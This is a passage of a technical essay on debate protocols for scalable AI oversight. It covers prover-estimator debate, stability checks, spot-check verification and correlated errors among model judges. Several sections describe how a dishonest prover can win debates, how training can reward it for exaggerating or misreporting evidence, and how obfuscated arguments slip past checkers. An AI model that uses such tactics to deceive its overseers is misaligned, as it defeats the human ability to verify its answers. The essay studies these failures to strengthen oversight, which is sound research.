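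The margin η also adds to the estimator's size. It has to be smaller than the honest prover's payoff, or the bound could not separate honest provers from dishonest ones. With a ρ of 4 and a depth of six, 1/η² is at least 268 million. When Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the estimator needs effort "comparable" to the prover's, they mean that the effort grows comparably with the size of the problem, and the constants can be very large. These figures are upper limits from one construction. A trained estimator might be far smaller, and the paper leaves open how small one could be.

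Theorem 6.2 uses the payoffs to draw a conclusion about training. It concerns a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then responds as well as it can. The prover has to commit first because the proof constructs the estimator for one particular prover, and a different prover may need a different estimator. In any such equilibrium, even an approximate one, the prover correctly answers a fraction of more than 1 − 5ε of the questions.

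This result assumes that at most a share ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions lack a stable argument, and that at most the same share have subclaims the prover cannot answer. With a ρ of 4 and a depth of six, a guarantee of 95% correct answers allows no more than about one question in 1.6 million to lack a stable argument. The limit is so low because the prover's loss on a question where the honest strategy fails could be thousands of times its reward on an ordinary one. Real training questions are unlikely to meet this standard without careful selection.

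Both theorems describe averages over a distribution of questions, so a dishonest prover may still win on a particular question. The payoff also tracks correctness only imperfectly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suspect that averaging is unavoidable. Li and colleagues later obtained a guarantee for every question with a protocol that explicitly checks stability.

### What training learns without a stable argument

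Brown-Cohen and Irving describe stability as "required for usefulness, but not for safety." Without it, the protocol is still sound but may not be complete, because it may reject true claims whose arguments are sensitive to small errors. The 2026 paper takes the same position, except for arguments that become stable through voting over many pieces of evidence, where safety also depends on the evidence being independent.

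The phrase fits best if people just don't use an answer that fails to win. In training, however, the reward also shapes the model. In the debate with 50 sound studies, an honest prover gets a reward of 0.02 when the estimator denies the claim. Answering no would have earned it 0.0625 in the opening for agreeing with the estimator. Training therefore pushes the prover towards the wrong answer as long as the estimator keeps denying the claim.

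That might not last. Once the prover answers no, the estimator does better by telling the truth, which makes yes the prover's better answer again. The theorems do not establish where this ends. On delicate questions, neither a right nor a wrong answer has a reliable advantage, and the prover may learn to guess or to follow the estimator's current estimates.

The honest strategy from the proof can even lose. Suppose the estimator opens with 100% in the same debate, then gives study probabilities that make the claim false. A prover who always says "too low" about true claims receives 0.0625, loses 0.25 in round 1, and recovers 0.02 from the judge, ending at about −0.17. The prover could have avoided this loss by saying "about right", but the completeness theorem no longer guarantees that some strategy will work against every estimator.

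Developers could at least notice a widespread failure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the prover's average payoff shows whether training has worked. If it is close to 1/ρ^(d+1) against a well-trained estimator, soundness implies that nearly all the answers are correct, even if the developers never established that the arguments were stable. A low average is harder to interpret, because the prover may be answering dishonestly, it may be unable to answer its own subclaims, or the questions may have no stable argument. The average also doesn't show which questions are responsible.

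When the prover also chooses what to produce, the pressure to have a stable argument probably works differently. A coding system trained this way can get more reward by writing software that many overlapping tests support, which would be welcome. But it would also learn to avoid correct solutions that are hard to test.

### Barnes's reservation

Beth Barnes, who with Christiano had described obfuscated arguments, praised the technical work in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. But she did not think it should change anyone's mind much about whether such arguments are a problem for methods that split questions recursively, and she called the paper's title a bit misleading. The July 2026 version keeps the title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, though its abstract claims only to mitigate the problem.

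Barnes did not think that prover-estimator debate solved the examples in her original post, because she had always seen obfuscation as a problem of completeness. Soundness is easy to get if the judge may disregard every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part is accepting the large, delicate arguments that honest debaters understand while rejecting those with a flaw that nobody can find.

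Barnes saw two ways debate might still succeed. First, obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct for most claims or because debaters usually have a compact, stable argument for anything they know. She thought counterexamples were easy to find but perhaps uncommon. The honest debaters in her experiments may have used the wrong tactics, and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Second, a protocol might detect whether the debaters understand an argument well enough to know which branch would contain a flaw if there were one. Such a protocol would also help with some honest arguments that are unstable in any form a person could follow.

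Jacob Pfau, who has written other papers on debate with Irving, asked why the result should not change people's minds. He thought that if most readers had not realised that obfuscation threatened only completeness, they should count the result as significant news. He agreed that finding out how often stable arguments exist was a priority, and proposed a test. The debaters see a textbook proof hidden from the judge, and argue about whether it uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. A dishonest debater can offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one has to appeal to what makes a proof natural. Pfau could not say what independent evidence would look like in that case.

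Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment. He said that later experiments on oversight had lacked the statistical power to detect obfuscation, and that his team wanted more studies with human participants and datasets designed to provoke the problem. The two sides do not disagree about the mathematics. The post leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments in practice, and Barnes's objection matters to the extent that they don't.

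### A first attempt with language models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) describe what they call the first full implementation of the protocol with language models. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. Two copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model played the prover and the estimator, and larger commercial models replaced the human judge. Following the leader-and-follower idea, they updated the estimator in every iteration and the prover only in every fifth.

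Neither debater learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60% with no clear upward trend. The small prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. In a sample debate from a model with three billion parameters, the estimator's probabilities remained near 50% throughout, and the prover made subclaims that had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, and the largest took four days to run 120 iterations.

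Guan and Hou call the failure structural, not merely an effect of scale. That is hard to establish because, as they acknowledge, the experiment used small models, shallow trees and noisy verdicts. The experiment also departs from the theory in ways that affect what it can show. The estimator learned from correct subclaim labels supplied by the stronger models, not from the game's payments. To reflect the stability requirement, Guan and Hou took a majority vote over repeated checks of the bottom claims. This reduces noise in the verdicts, but an argument that needs every subclaim to hold is just as unstable when the judge is reliable.

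The experiment is better evidence about a practical obstacle that comes before stability. The completeness theorem assumes a prover that can split a claim into relevant subclaims and answer all of them, and these models could not. Guan and Hou recommend first establishing reliable verdicts, coherent subclaims and a calibrated estimator, and only then testing deep trees with hidden flaws. They did not test obfuscated arguments or compare stable arguments with unstable ones, so their work does not test the theory's main prediction, that honest provers win with stable arguments and can lose with unstable ones.

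## Checking stability during a debate, and what it costs

In prover-estimator debate, the designers choose a ρ, base the rewards on it, and rely on the prover to find arguments that are stable enough. They could also test stability directly, because anyone who knows the aggregator and a list of answers can compute ρ. A 2026 protocol by Li and colleagues makes this calculation part of the debate. A prover whose argument is too sensitive loses immediately. If the argument passes, the opponent uses the weights from the same calculation to decide which subclaim to examine.

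### The protocol

The second debater gives no probabilities here and is simply an opponent. The designers fix the aggregator, the depth d and an upper limit on ρ. The prover answers the question, and each level then has three steps:

1. The prover splits the current claim into q subclaims and commits to an answer, true or false, for each. If the aggregator doesn't turn these into the answer that the prover has already given for the claim, the prover loses.
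2. The opponent solves the dual linear program at the prover's answers. If ρ is above the limit, the prover loses.
3. Otherwise, the opponent picks one subclaim at random, with probabilities proportional to the dual weights. The debate continues with that subclaim and the prover's answer to it.

At the bottom, the judge answers one question, and the prover wins if its own answer matches.

In the museum example, the dual weights were 1 for the canvas and ½ for each of the three experts. If the prover states that all four subclaims are true, the opponent picks the canvas with probability 40% and each expert with probability 20%. If the painting fails the museum's test, either the canvas comes from the wrong period or at least two attributions are unsound, so the opponent has at least a 40% chance of picking a false subclaim. An opponent who picked all four subclaims with equal probability would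 have only a 25% chance if only the canvas subclaim were false.

### Why the opponent catches lies

Suppose the prover answers the current claim wrongly, and its answers to the subclaims pass both tests. Let B be the set of subclaims it answered wrongly. B cannot be empty, because the aggregator turns correct answers into the correct conclusion, and the prover's answers led to the wrong one. Reversing every answer in B would make all the answers correct, which would reverse the conclusion. B is therefore a sensitive block at the prover's answers.

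The dual weights in any sensitive block add up to at least 1, and all the weights together add up to at most ρ. Therefore

P[the opponent picks a subclaim in B] = (Σ tᵢ over B) / (Σ tᵢ over all subclaims) ≥ 1/ρ.

If the opponent picks a subclaim in B, the prover must also defend a wrong answer at the next level, where the same bound applies. Over d levels, the probability that the prover either fails a test or reaches the judge with a wrong answer is at least ρ^−d. This holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power and adapts its later subclaims to the opponent's earlier picks.

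Suppose a prover claims that most of 99 studies are sound and names 66 of them as sound. Each of the 66 has a dual weight of 1/17, and the other 33 have a weight of 0. As before, ρ is about 3.88, which is within a limit of 4. The opponent picks one of the 66 with equal probability. If the claim is false, at most 49 studies are sound, so at least 17 of the 66 are unsound, and a pick finds one with probability at least 17/66, or about 26%. With 16 independent picks, the chance of missing every unsound study is below 1%. If the prover names only 50 studies as sound, ρ is 50, which exceeds the limit, so the prover loses before anyone examines a study.

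An honest prover wins every debate, whatever the opponent does, if it has a stable argument at every level and can answer all the subclaims. A single loss is therefore enough to reject an answer. With a ρ of 4 and three levels, the opponent catches a wrong answer at least once in 64 debates on average, and after 293 debates the chance of missing it is below 1%. In general, Li and colleagues' method needs on the order of ρ^d·log n debates for a question of length n, where d is the number of levels.

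The protocol is usable against obfuscated arguments because the opponent never has to know which subclaims are false, but it does not exclude all such arguments. Suppose a prover splits the numbers up to RSA-2048 into ten intervals and says that none contains a factor. This argument has a ρ of 10, so it fails a limit of 4. But Barnes and Christiano's other construction, in which a false statement F rests on "A" and "if A, then F", has a ρ of only 2 and passes. The opponent has an even chance of picking the false claim at each level, so the chance of picking it at all d levels is 2^−d. The tree has 2^d bottom statements, so the opponent does no better than by picking one at random.

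### Guarantees compared

The protocol handles the same class of questions as prover-estimator debate but gives stronger guarantees.

| | Prover-estimator debate | Protocol of Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | On average over a distribution of questions | On every single question |
| Equilibrium | Stackelberg, with the prover committing first | Dominant strategies for both debaters |
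| Stability | The payments presuppose it | The opponent checks it at each level |
| Wrong answer with an unstable argument | A good enough estimator keeps the average payoff low | The prover loses at once |
| Debates needed | On the order of ρ^d | On the order of ρ^d, times log n for near certainty |

A *dominant strategy* is one that a player can't improve on, whatever the other player does. The estimator in prover-estimator debate has to be tailored to one prover, but here the opponent uses the same strategy whoever it faces. Li and colleagues expect this to make training much more stable, which is plausible, but their paper contains no training runs to test it.

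The honest strategy is dominant only on questions that have a stable argument. On a close question, the check can reward lying. Suppose that 50 of 99 studies are sound, the limit on ρ is 4, and the judge settles each study directly. The prover has three main options:

- It can tell the truth, name the 50 sound studies, and lose every time.
- It can give the right conclusion but exaggerate, naming 66 sound studies. Sixteen of these are unsound, so it loses about 24% of debates.
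- It can give the wrong conclusion and name 66 unsound studies. Seventeen of these are sound, so it loses about 26% of debates.

A prover gets much more reward for exaggerating than for telling the truth, and barely more for the right conclusion than for the wrong one. Repeated debates would expose both lies and show the developers that neither answer had survived. In training, however, a prover that wins three debates out of four is strongly rewarded for misreporting the evidence. The developers might avoid this by giving the prover a modest reward for declining a question, but the published protocol requires a yes or a no.

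### A lower bound on the number of questions

Li and colleagues prove that if a debate can use human judgment only by asking questions, no protocol can check the same tree with substantially fewer questions, so the factor ρ^d is not a weakness of this particular protocol.

The theorem treats the opponent and the judge as one checker, who sees the entire tree and can talk to the prover freely. Suppose ρ, computed at the true answers, is at least some fixed value at every claim. For any checker who asks at most m questions, there is another possible set of judge's answers that reverses the conclusion but changes the checker's probability of accepting by at most m/ρ^d. A checker who wants to be right at least 90% of the time in both cases must therefore ask at least 0.8·ρ^d questions.

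If each claim has 99 subclaims, a tree of depth three has 970,299 bottom questions. At that depth, ρ^d is 64 when ρ is 4 and 125,000 when ρ is 50. A debate about two-to-one majorities can therefore avoid nearly all the work of reading the tree, but with majorities of 50 to 49, debate reduces that work only about eightfold.

The billing software from the first example shows why the bound holds. The software is correct only if all nine bottom statements are true, and they are. Suppose a checker asks at most three questions, chosen at random by any method. The probabilities of asking about each of the nine statements add up to at most three, so there is at least one statement that the checker asks about no more than a third of the time. If that statement were false and the rest stayed true, the software would be faulty, and the checker would miss the fault at least two thirds of the time.

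The general proof uses a sensitive block in place of the single statement. Write R for the fractional block sensitivity of the whole tree, treated as one aggregator of its bottom questions. Draw one sensitive block at random, in proportion to the optimal weights in the first linear program. The weights of the blocks that contain a given question add up to at most 1, and all the weights add up to R, so each question has at most a 1/R chance of being in the drawn block. The expected number of the checker's m questions that fall in the block is therefore at most m/R, so for some block, the checker asks a question in it with probability at most m/R. Reversing the judge's answers on that block reverses the conclusion, and the checker can't detect the change unless it asks a question there.

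We still need to show that R is at least ρ^d. No matter how the checker divides its attention among the top subclaims, some sensitive block of them gets at most 1/ρ of it. Within each subclaim in that block, some sensitive block of its own subclaims gets at most 1/ρ of the attention given to that subclaim, and so on down the tree. After d levels, the checker gives the resulting set of bottom questions at most ρ^−d of its attention.

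This argument works only if all the bottom questions are different. If the nine statements about the billing software were one statement repeated nine times, a single answer would settle the debate. The same dataset or measurement often appears more than once in a real argument, so checking it could take fewer questions than the bound suggests.

It also treats the judge as a black box, so the only way to learn an answer is to ask. This assumption matters a great deal, as the primality example shows. An argument that checks every candidate factor has an enormous ρ, yet the Miller-Rabin test quickly establishes that RSA-2048 is not prime, because divisibility has a known arithmetic structure that the test can use. Classical interactive proofs use the same kind of access to the inside of a computation. Li and colleagues find it implausible that anyone could read the "code" of human judgment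 in this way, but they leave open whether a weaker assumption about it would allow better protocols.

The bound counts the opponent's questions together with the judge's, so it isn't a bound on human labour alone. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge answers only one question but the opponent checks the whole tree, so the protocol is consistent with the bound.

### Solving the linear program

The opponent also has to compute ρ, and how hard this is depends on the aggregator. With q subclaims there are up to 2^q − 1 sensitive blocks, and each adds a constraint to the dual program. Ten subclaims therefore add at most 1,023 constraints, thirty add at most about a billion, and 99 add at most about 6 × 10^29.

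Symmetric rules, which depend only on how many subclaims are true, avoid this rapid growth. There is always an optimal solution that gives every subclaim marked true the same weight and every subclaim marked false another, so only two unknowns remain. If 66 of 99 studies are marked true, there are at most 2,277 kinds of block to consider. For rules of the form "at least k of q", the formula given earlier makes even this calculation unnecessary. A debate over 99 studies is therefore easy for this opponent, while the bound on the estimator's size in prover-estimator debate contains a factor of about 10^89 for the same studies.

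Other rules are harder. If studies count in proportion to their size, the opponent has to look for sets of studies with low total weight whose combined size is enough to change the result. This is a version of the knapsack problem, which has no known fast method in general but is manageable when the sizes are modest whole numbers. With an arbitrary rule, even telling whether any change in the answers would reverse the conclusion can be infeasible, because that is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of a computationally hard problem. Li and colleagues describe the opponent's strategy as efficiently computable but give no running time for the linear program. They assume that all parties agree on a simple aggregator at the start, so designers could restrict debates to rules whose weights are easy to find.

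An approximate solution also works, but it can lower the opponent's chance of catching a lie. The soundness proof requires only that each sensitive block weighs at least 1 and that the total is within the limit. If the opponent finds valid weights that add up to 5 when the lowest possible total is 4, its chance of catching a lie at that level falls from one in four to one in five.

The honest prover needs protection against a dishonest opponent who calls a stable argument unstable. The first linear program always has an optimal solution that uses at most q blocks, so the debate can require an opponent who objects to list those blocks with their weights. Anyone can then check the objection by reversing the answers in each block, running the aggregator, and adding up the weights. For 50 sound studies out of 99, the list would contain those 50 studies, each as its own block. Verifying that an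 argument is stable can be much harder, since the weights have to work for every block.

### What the check leaves open

The stability check depends only on the aggregator and the prover's stated answers, not on the true answers, so the opponent can run it even on subclaims that neither debater can settle. For the same reason, passing it is little guide to the real evidence. A prover can make any majority look stable by claiming that all 99 studies are sound, which gives a ρ of 1.98. Exposing a false claim then depends on the random pick and eventually on the judge.

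Checking stability doesn't test whether the aggregator is the right rule for the claim. In the running example of Li and colleagues, a statistical assumption is justified if a majority of the correct published papers support it. They introduce this as a rule that people would accept, and they require that human judges can easily verify that a rule fits its claim. If a majority of papers is a poor guide to the truth, the debate will reliably establish the wrong thing. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a similar danger in safety research done by AI agents, where people could combine individually correct results into an overconfident assessment. According to an accompanying post of the same title, debate might not prevent this because existing protocols have no good way to aggregate correlated evidence. The linear program can't establish that pieces of evidence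 are independent either.

The prover also chooses which evidence to present. Suppose only 120 of a field's 300 studies of a drug find that it works. A prover who lists 99 studies, 80 of them favourable, can answer every subclaim truthfully. ρ is 80/31, or about 2.6, and the opponent won't find a lie however many subclaims it samples.

One remedy is to turn the hidden assumption into a subclaim, so that the rule requires both a favourable majority and a complete list. The new subclaim is a sensitive block by itself and adds exactly 1 to ρ, which becomes about 3.6. The opponent then challenges the completeness of the list in 28% of debates. This rule suits only a prover who argues for the drug, because a prover who argues against it could win by submitting an incomplete list and admitting that it is incomplete. The remedy can also exclude an honest argument. With 66 favourable studies out of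 99, ρ rises from 3.88 to 4.88, which would be over a limit of 4.

Errors by the judge cause a different problem, because the protocol treats the judge's answer at the bottom level as true. If the judge makes random errors 5% of the time, an honest prover loses 5% of debates, and with a ρ of 4 and three levels, a dishonest prover might lose only 6.4%. The developers could no longer reject an answer after a single loss, and would need thousands of debates to tell the two provers apart. Asking several people each question and taking the majority answer would remove most of this noise.

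A mistake that most people share would survive the vote. The prover would then have to repeat the mistake to win, even if it could give the correct answer. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, separates noise from systematic error for this reason. Enough sampling can overcome noise, but the procedure as a whole also has to withstand judges who are systematically wrong. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, argue that human evaluators' biases can lead to such systematic errors in scalable oversight. A low ρ gives some protection if the mistake affects only a few subclaims, but the stability check can't show how many it affects.

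### One prover and random spot checks

If an argument can tolerate some wrong judgments, checking it may not require a second debater. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate relies on two equally capable models, at least one of which has to argue for the truth. They replace the opponent with cryptographic tools and random checks.

This can't work for every argument. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no single-prover proof system can efficiently verify every computation that consults an oracle such as human judgment. Roughly, if the result depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check every answer. Chen and colleagues therefore require the computation to be *ε-robust*, meaning that on every input, its result stays the same if at most a fraction ε of the judge's answers change. When a changed answer leads to different follow-up questions,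 they recalculate those questions before counting further changes.

The simplest of their protocols has four steps:

1. The prover carries out the whole computation and records every question to the judge with its answer.
2. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, so that it can't alter any entry later.
3. It gives a short proof that, if one accepts the recorded answers, the computation was carried out correctly and leads to the claimed result.
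4. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and puts those questions to the judge.

If more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers are wrong, the chance that every spot check misses them is at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is less than 1/e², or about 14%. If no more than that fraction are wrong, the result is still right because of robustness. With an ε of 1%, the verifier asks 200 questions, whether the record has ten thousand entries or a billion. This version is secure only if the prover can't break the fingerprint. Chen and colleagues also have versions that are secure against a prover with unlimited computing power, but these need more communication and more rounds.

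ε-robustness implies stability, with a ρ of at most about 1/ε, as Li and colleagues note. The reverse is not true. In the argument that requires a complete list as well as a favourable majority, ρ is below 5, but a single error about the list overturns the conclusion. In a list of 100 subclaims, the argument therefore can't tolerate even 1% of errors, and random spot checks would seldom hit the one subclaim that matters most. Dual weights direct the opponent to it about a fifth of the time.

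Uneven weights help with simple majorities too. In an argument with three levels, where each claim has 99 subclaims and 66 are true under every true claim, a prover must corrupt at least 17³ = 4,913 of the 970,299 bottom answers, or about 0.5%, to overturn the result. Spot checks would then take 2/ε questions, or about 395. The opponent in the stability-checking debate needs about 117 for the same chance of catching a lie, because it asks none about subclaims that the prover has already marked as false.

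The greater difference is in how much the prover has to write down. Chen and colleagues need an explicit description of the whole computation before the proof begins, and the prover has to run all of it, including every question to the judge. Their single prover thus has much the same burden as the debaters in doubly-efficient debate. In a recursive debate, the prover invents subclaims as it goes and develops only one path through the tree. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem the case in which people can't even describe how to do the task, and that case is the one that makes recursive debate attractive. They also leave open which realistic oversight tasks are robust, and whether adding redundancy can make more of them so. Redundancy can't make every task robust, since rewriting a proof whose steps must all hold doesn't by itself make it robust.

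Their second setting does not require robustness. It assumes instead that the oracle's answers follow a polynomial of low degree, which lets the prover encode all its questions as one polynomial G and all the answers as another, F. The verifier picks a random point u and checks that F(u) matches the oracle's answer to G(u). Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so the verifier can expose almost any false record with a single question, even when the argument depends on every answer. The lower bound of Li and colleagues does not apply here because it assumes an oracle without known structure.

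A database can be put into this form because a standard construction extends any table of bits to a polynomial. Human judgment fits much less naturally, because the random point u usually corresponds to no real question that a person could answer. Chen and colleagues present the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn. Until someone finds structure of that kind in human judgment, robustness is the more relevant of their two conditions for debates that end with a human judge.

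## Independent errors and errors that occur together

The stability parameter ρ allows for the worst way errors could combine. Most familiar calculations about voting assume that errors are independent, so one expert's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under that assumption, some arguments look millions of times safer than they do when measured by ρ. The first version of prover-estimator debate, from 2025, used independent evidence to make arguments stable, but its main theorem contained an error.

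### Noise stability

The standard measure for independent errors is *noise stability*, which O'Donnell treats at length in his textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2014). Choose the answers to all q subclaims by fair coin flips and apply the aggregator. Then reverse each answer independently with probability ε and apply the aggregator again. A rule is noise-stable if the conclusion seldom changes. (The textbook uses the letter ρ for the correlation between the two sets of answers, 1 − 2ε, which is unrelated to the ρ of debate.)

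| Rule | Probability that the conclusion changes | Value at ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| One subclaim decides (a "dictator") | ε | 0.01 |
| Majority of a large number | about arccos(1 − 2ε)/π | 0.064 |
| Parity of q | (1 − (1 − 2ε)^q)/2 | 0.43 for q = 99 |
| All q must hold | 2^(1−q) · (1 − (1 − ε)^q) | 0.0002 for q = 10 |

The majority changes surprisingly often because random answers produce close votes. If 99 subclaims are each decided by a coin flip, the number of true ones is typically within about five of an even split, so reversing a few can change the result.

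Even so, a majority vote over many subclaims is close to the most noise-stable rule among those that return yes and no equally often and give no single subclaim much influence. Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz (2010) proved this result, the "Majority is Stablest" theorem, in *Noise stability of functions with low influences*. A dictator, which follows a single subclaim, is more stable, but only because it ignores all the other evidence.

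These values do not carry over to debate, because noise stability averages over all possible answers, while ρ describes the answers that are actually correct. "All ten must hold" looks about 340 times more stable than a majority because random answers almost never make all ten subclaims true, so the conclusion is nearly always "false" and stays false after a little noise. An honest prover who defends a true claim under this rule is in the one case out of 1,024 where all ten are true, and there the same 1% noise overturns the conclusion 9.6% of the time.

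### Independent errors at one set of answers

Noise stability also differs from ρ in assuming that errors are independent, and holding the true answers fixed shows how much that assumption matters. The definition of ρ requires only that each answer be wrong with probability ε, and its bound holds for every pattern of errors that meets this condition. Independent errors at rate ε meet it, so they overturn the conclusion with probability at most ρ·ε. The actual probability is often far lower than this bound, and the next table compares the two for 99 subclaims and ε = 5%.

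| Rule and true answers | Wrong conclusion, independent errors | Wrong conclusion, worst pattern |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold, 99 true | 99.4% | 100% |
| Majority, 50 true | 41% | 100% |
| Majority, 66 true | about 4 in a billion | 19.4% |
| Majority, 99 true | less than 1 in 10^37 | 9.9% |

When 66 subclaims are true and errors are independent, three or four of them fail on average, but the majority is lost only if at least 17 fail. In the worst pattern of errors, exactly 17 fail together. Independence gives almost no protection when the conclusion needs every subclaim to hold, because a single error is enough to defeat it.

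Under complete dependence, one fault makes all 66 true subclaims fail together 5% of the time, so the conclusion is wrong 5% of the time. The worst pattern raises this to 19.4% because only 17 subclaims, the minimum needed to make the conclusion wrong, fail at once, and none fail when the conclusion is right. A different 17 can fail each time the conclusion is wrong.

A limit on ρ can therefore reject arguments that are quite reliable. If 55 of 99 subclaims are true, ρ is 55/6, or about 9.2, well over a limit of 4. But with independent errors at a rate of 1%, the majority would be wrong only about once in 80,000 cases. A protocol could accept many such arguments if the errors were known to be independent.

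### The definition of 2025

Brown-Cohen and colleagues tried to use independence in their June 2025 preprint. In that version, the estimator went through the subclaims in order and gave each one a probability conditional on the answers the protocol had already drawn for the earlier ones. An argument was stable if changing each of these conditional probabilities by less than ε, whatever the earlier answers were, always changed the probability of the conclusion by less than a fixed fraction of ε.

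In the main construction this fraction was one half, so errors would shrink as they moved up the tree. A 1% error at the bottom would become less than 0.5% one level up and less than 0.25% at the next. Errors cannot shrink this way under the current definition, because ρ is never below 1.

Few arguments reduce errors on their own, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues used majority votes to build arguments that do. They assumed that each basic question has many pieces of supporting evidence, and that each piece is almost certainly right whatever the others show. Their Theorem 8.3 writes the argument as a circuit of "and" and "or" steps, with majority votes placed before each step. Each majority vote is taken over several copies of everything below it, and every copy uses fresh evidence. If nine copies are each wrong 1.5% of the time, independently, their majority is wrong less than once in ten million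 cases.

The number of copies multiplies at each level, so with nine votes at each of six levels, every basic question needs 9^6 = 531,441 independent pieces of evidence. The construction showed that stable arguments exist in principle, but for deep trees it required more independent evidence than most questions could have.

According to the July 2026 version, the preprint's main theorem contained an error that came from the definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who had joined the project, found and fixed it. The new definition limits marginal probabilities, and the paper no longer contains the voting construction.

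Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't describe the error in more detail, so the following account is a reconstruction from the completeness proof in the preprint's appendix. The proof limits the estimator's errors only along the answers the protocol actually draws. The definition, however, guarantees a small effect on the conclusion only if the errors are small after every possible sequence of earlier answers. An estimator could therefore make large errors in sequences the protocol seldom draws and still satisfy the proof's limit.

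One example is a majority of nine votes that should all be yes. As long as every earlier vote was yes, a dishonest estimator gives each of the first five votes a 1% chance of being no and each of the last four a 0% chance. Once a no has appeared, it declares every later vote a certain no.

In 95% of debates the protocol draws nine yeses, and the prover sees no error larger than one percentage point. If errors were that small after every sequence of votes, the majority would be wrong about once in 80 million debates. It is actually wrong in 4.9% of them, because a no among the first five votes turns all the later votes into noes. The old theorem still fails when we count the rare debates in which the prover sees a 100-point error. The largest error the prover sees then averages 5.9 points, and the error in the conclusion is more than four fifths of that, when the theorem says it should be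 less than half.

The prover in the corrected protocol detects the trick because it works from marginal probabilities, which are the probabilities before the protocol draws anything. Each of the last five votes has a 4.9% marginal probability of being no, so the prover finds an error of 4.9 points in every debate.

The correction makes voting much less useful. Suppose an argument needs all ten of its subclaims to hold, which gives it a ρ of 10, and the prover replaces each subclaim with the majority of nine votes, all of which agree. Each majority has a ρ of 9/5, and the errors in separate majorities need not overlap, so the new argument has a ρ of 18. Voting therefore makes the argument less stable under the new definition, which doesn't assume that the votes' errors are independent, even though it made the argument safer under the old one.

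### A fault that many votes share

That caution matters because real evidence can have a *common-cause failure*, one hidden fault that makes many pieces of evidence wrong at once, such as a contaminated reagent that every laboratory bought from the same supplier. If the fault occurs with probability ε and makes every vote wrong, a majority of nine votes fails with probability ε, and adding more votes does not help. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, an unreviewed online post about the 2025 preprint, points out that each piece of evidence still has an error rate of exactly ε. Checking each piece separately therefore reveals nothing unusual.

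Partial dependence also limits what votes can add. Suppose that n votes have the same error rate and that the errors of every pair have a correlation of c. The share of wrong votes then varies as much from case to case as it would with

n / (1 + (n − 1)·c)

independent votes. Statisticians call this the *effective number* of votes. As n grows, it approaches 1/c and never exceeds it. With a correlation of just 0.01, a hundred votes are worth about 50 independent ones, and ten billion are worth 100. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a ceiling of this kind for panels of language models that judge other models' answers.

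The effective number can still overstate how reliable the majority is, because it measures how much the share of wrong votes varies, not how often the majority is wrong. Suppose each of 100 votes is wrong 1% of the time. If the votes were independent, the majority would practically never be wrong. But a correlation of 0.01 is compatible with a hidden fault that makes slightly more than half of the votes, and therefore the majority, wrong in four cases out of 10,000.

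The post uses Cantelli's inequality, a standard bound on how often a quantity can stray far from its average, to show how bad this can get. For a very large number of interchangeable votes, the probability of a wrong majority is at most

c·ε(1 − ε) / (c·ε(1 − ε) + (½ − ε)²).

With both c and ε at 0.01, this comes to 0.04%, which matches the hidden fault in the example. The risk is small, but adding more votes doesn't reduce it further.

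The post is also wrong to present a total blind spot, where all the votes fail together, as the extreme case, because a fault that makes only a bare majority of votes wrong can overturn more conclusions. If each vote has a 1% error rate, a total blind spot overturns 1% of conclusions. With the same error rate per vote, a fault that makes a bare majority wrong can occur almost 2% of the time, and so overturn almost 2% of conclusions. This is why ρ is 1.98 for a unanimous vote of 99.

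### Programs and models that fail together

Software engineers met this problem in the 1980s, when they hoped to make critical systems very reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking a majority vote of the versions' outputs. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple missile-defence problem, and the researchers ran each version on a million test inputs.

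Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. The students had not copied from each other, but they had worked from the same specification, and inputs that are hard for one programmer tend to be hard for others.

Language models share much more than a specification, since their training data overlap heavily. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched a third of the time. In a second dataset with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the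 same architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture.

The comparison with random choice probably exaggerates how much the models have in common. Some wrong options are more tempting than others and would attract even models with nothing else in common. Mistakes in the answer key could also create apparent shared errors, because accurate models that agree on the right answer would all be marked wrong. For a majority vote, however, it doesn't matter whether the models fail together because of their training or because of the question.

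Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for another source of agreement, namely accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time are both right on 81% of questions by chance. Their measure is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is zero for independent models of the given accuracies. It also uses the probabilities that a model gives to each option, so two models that choose different wrong answers count as disagreeing. By this measure too, the mistakes of more capable models are more alike.

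Goel and colleagues then had nine models mark free-text answers as right or wrong without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of the answers from a Llama model that was more accurate on the multiple-choice version. A language model that replaces the human judge in a debate may therefore fail to penalize a prover for mistakes that the judge would also make.

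Several papers from 2026 estimate what a panel of models is worth:

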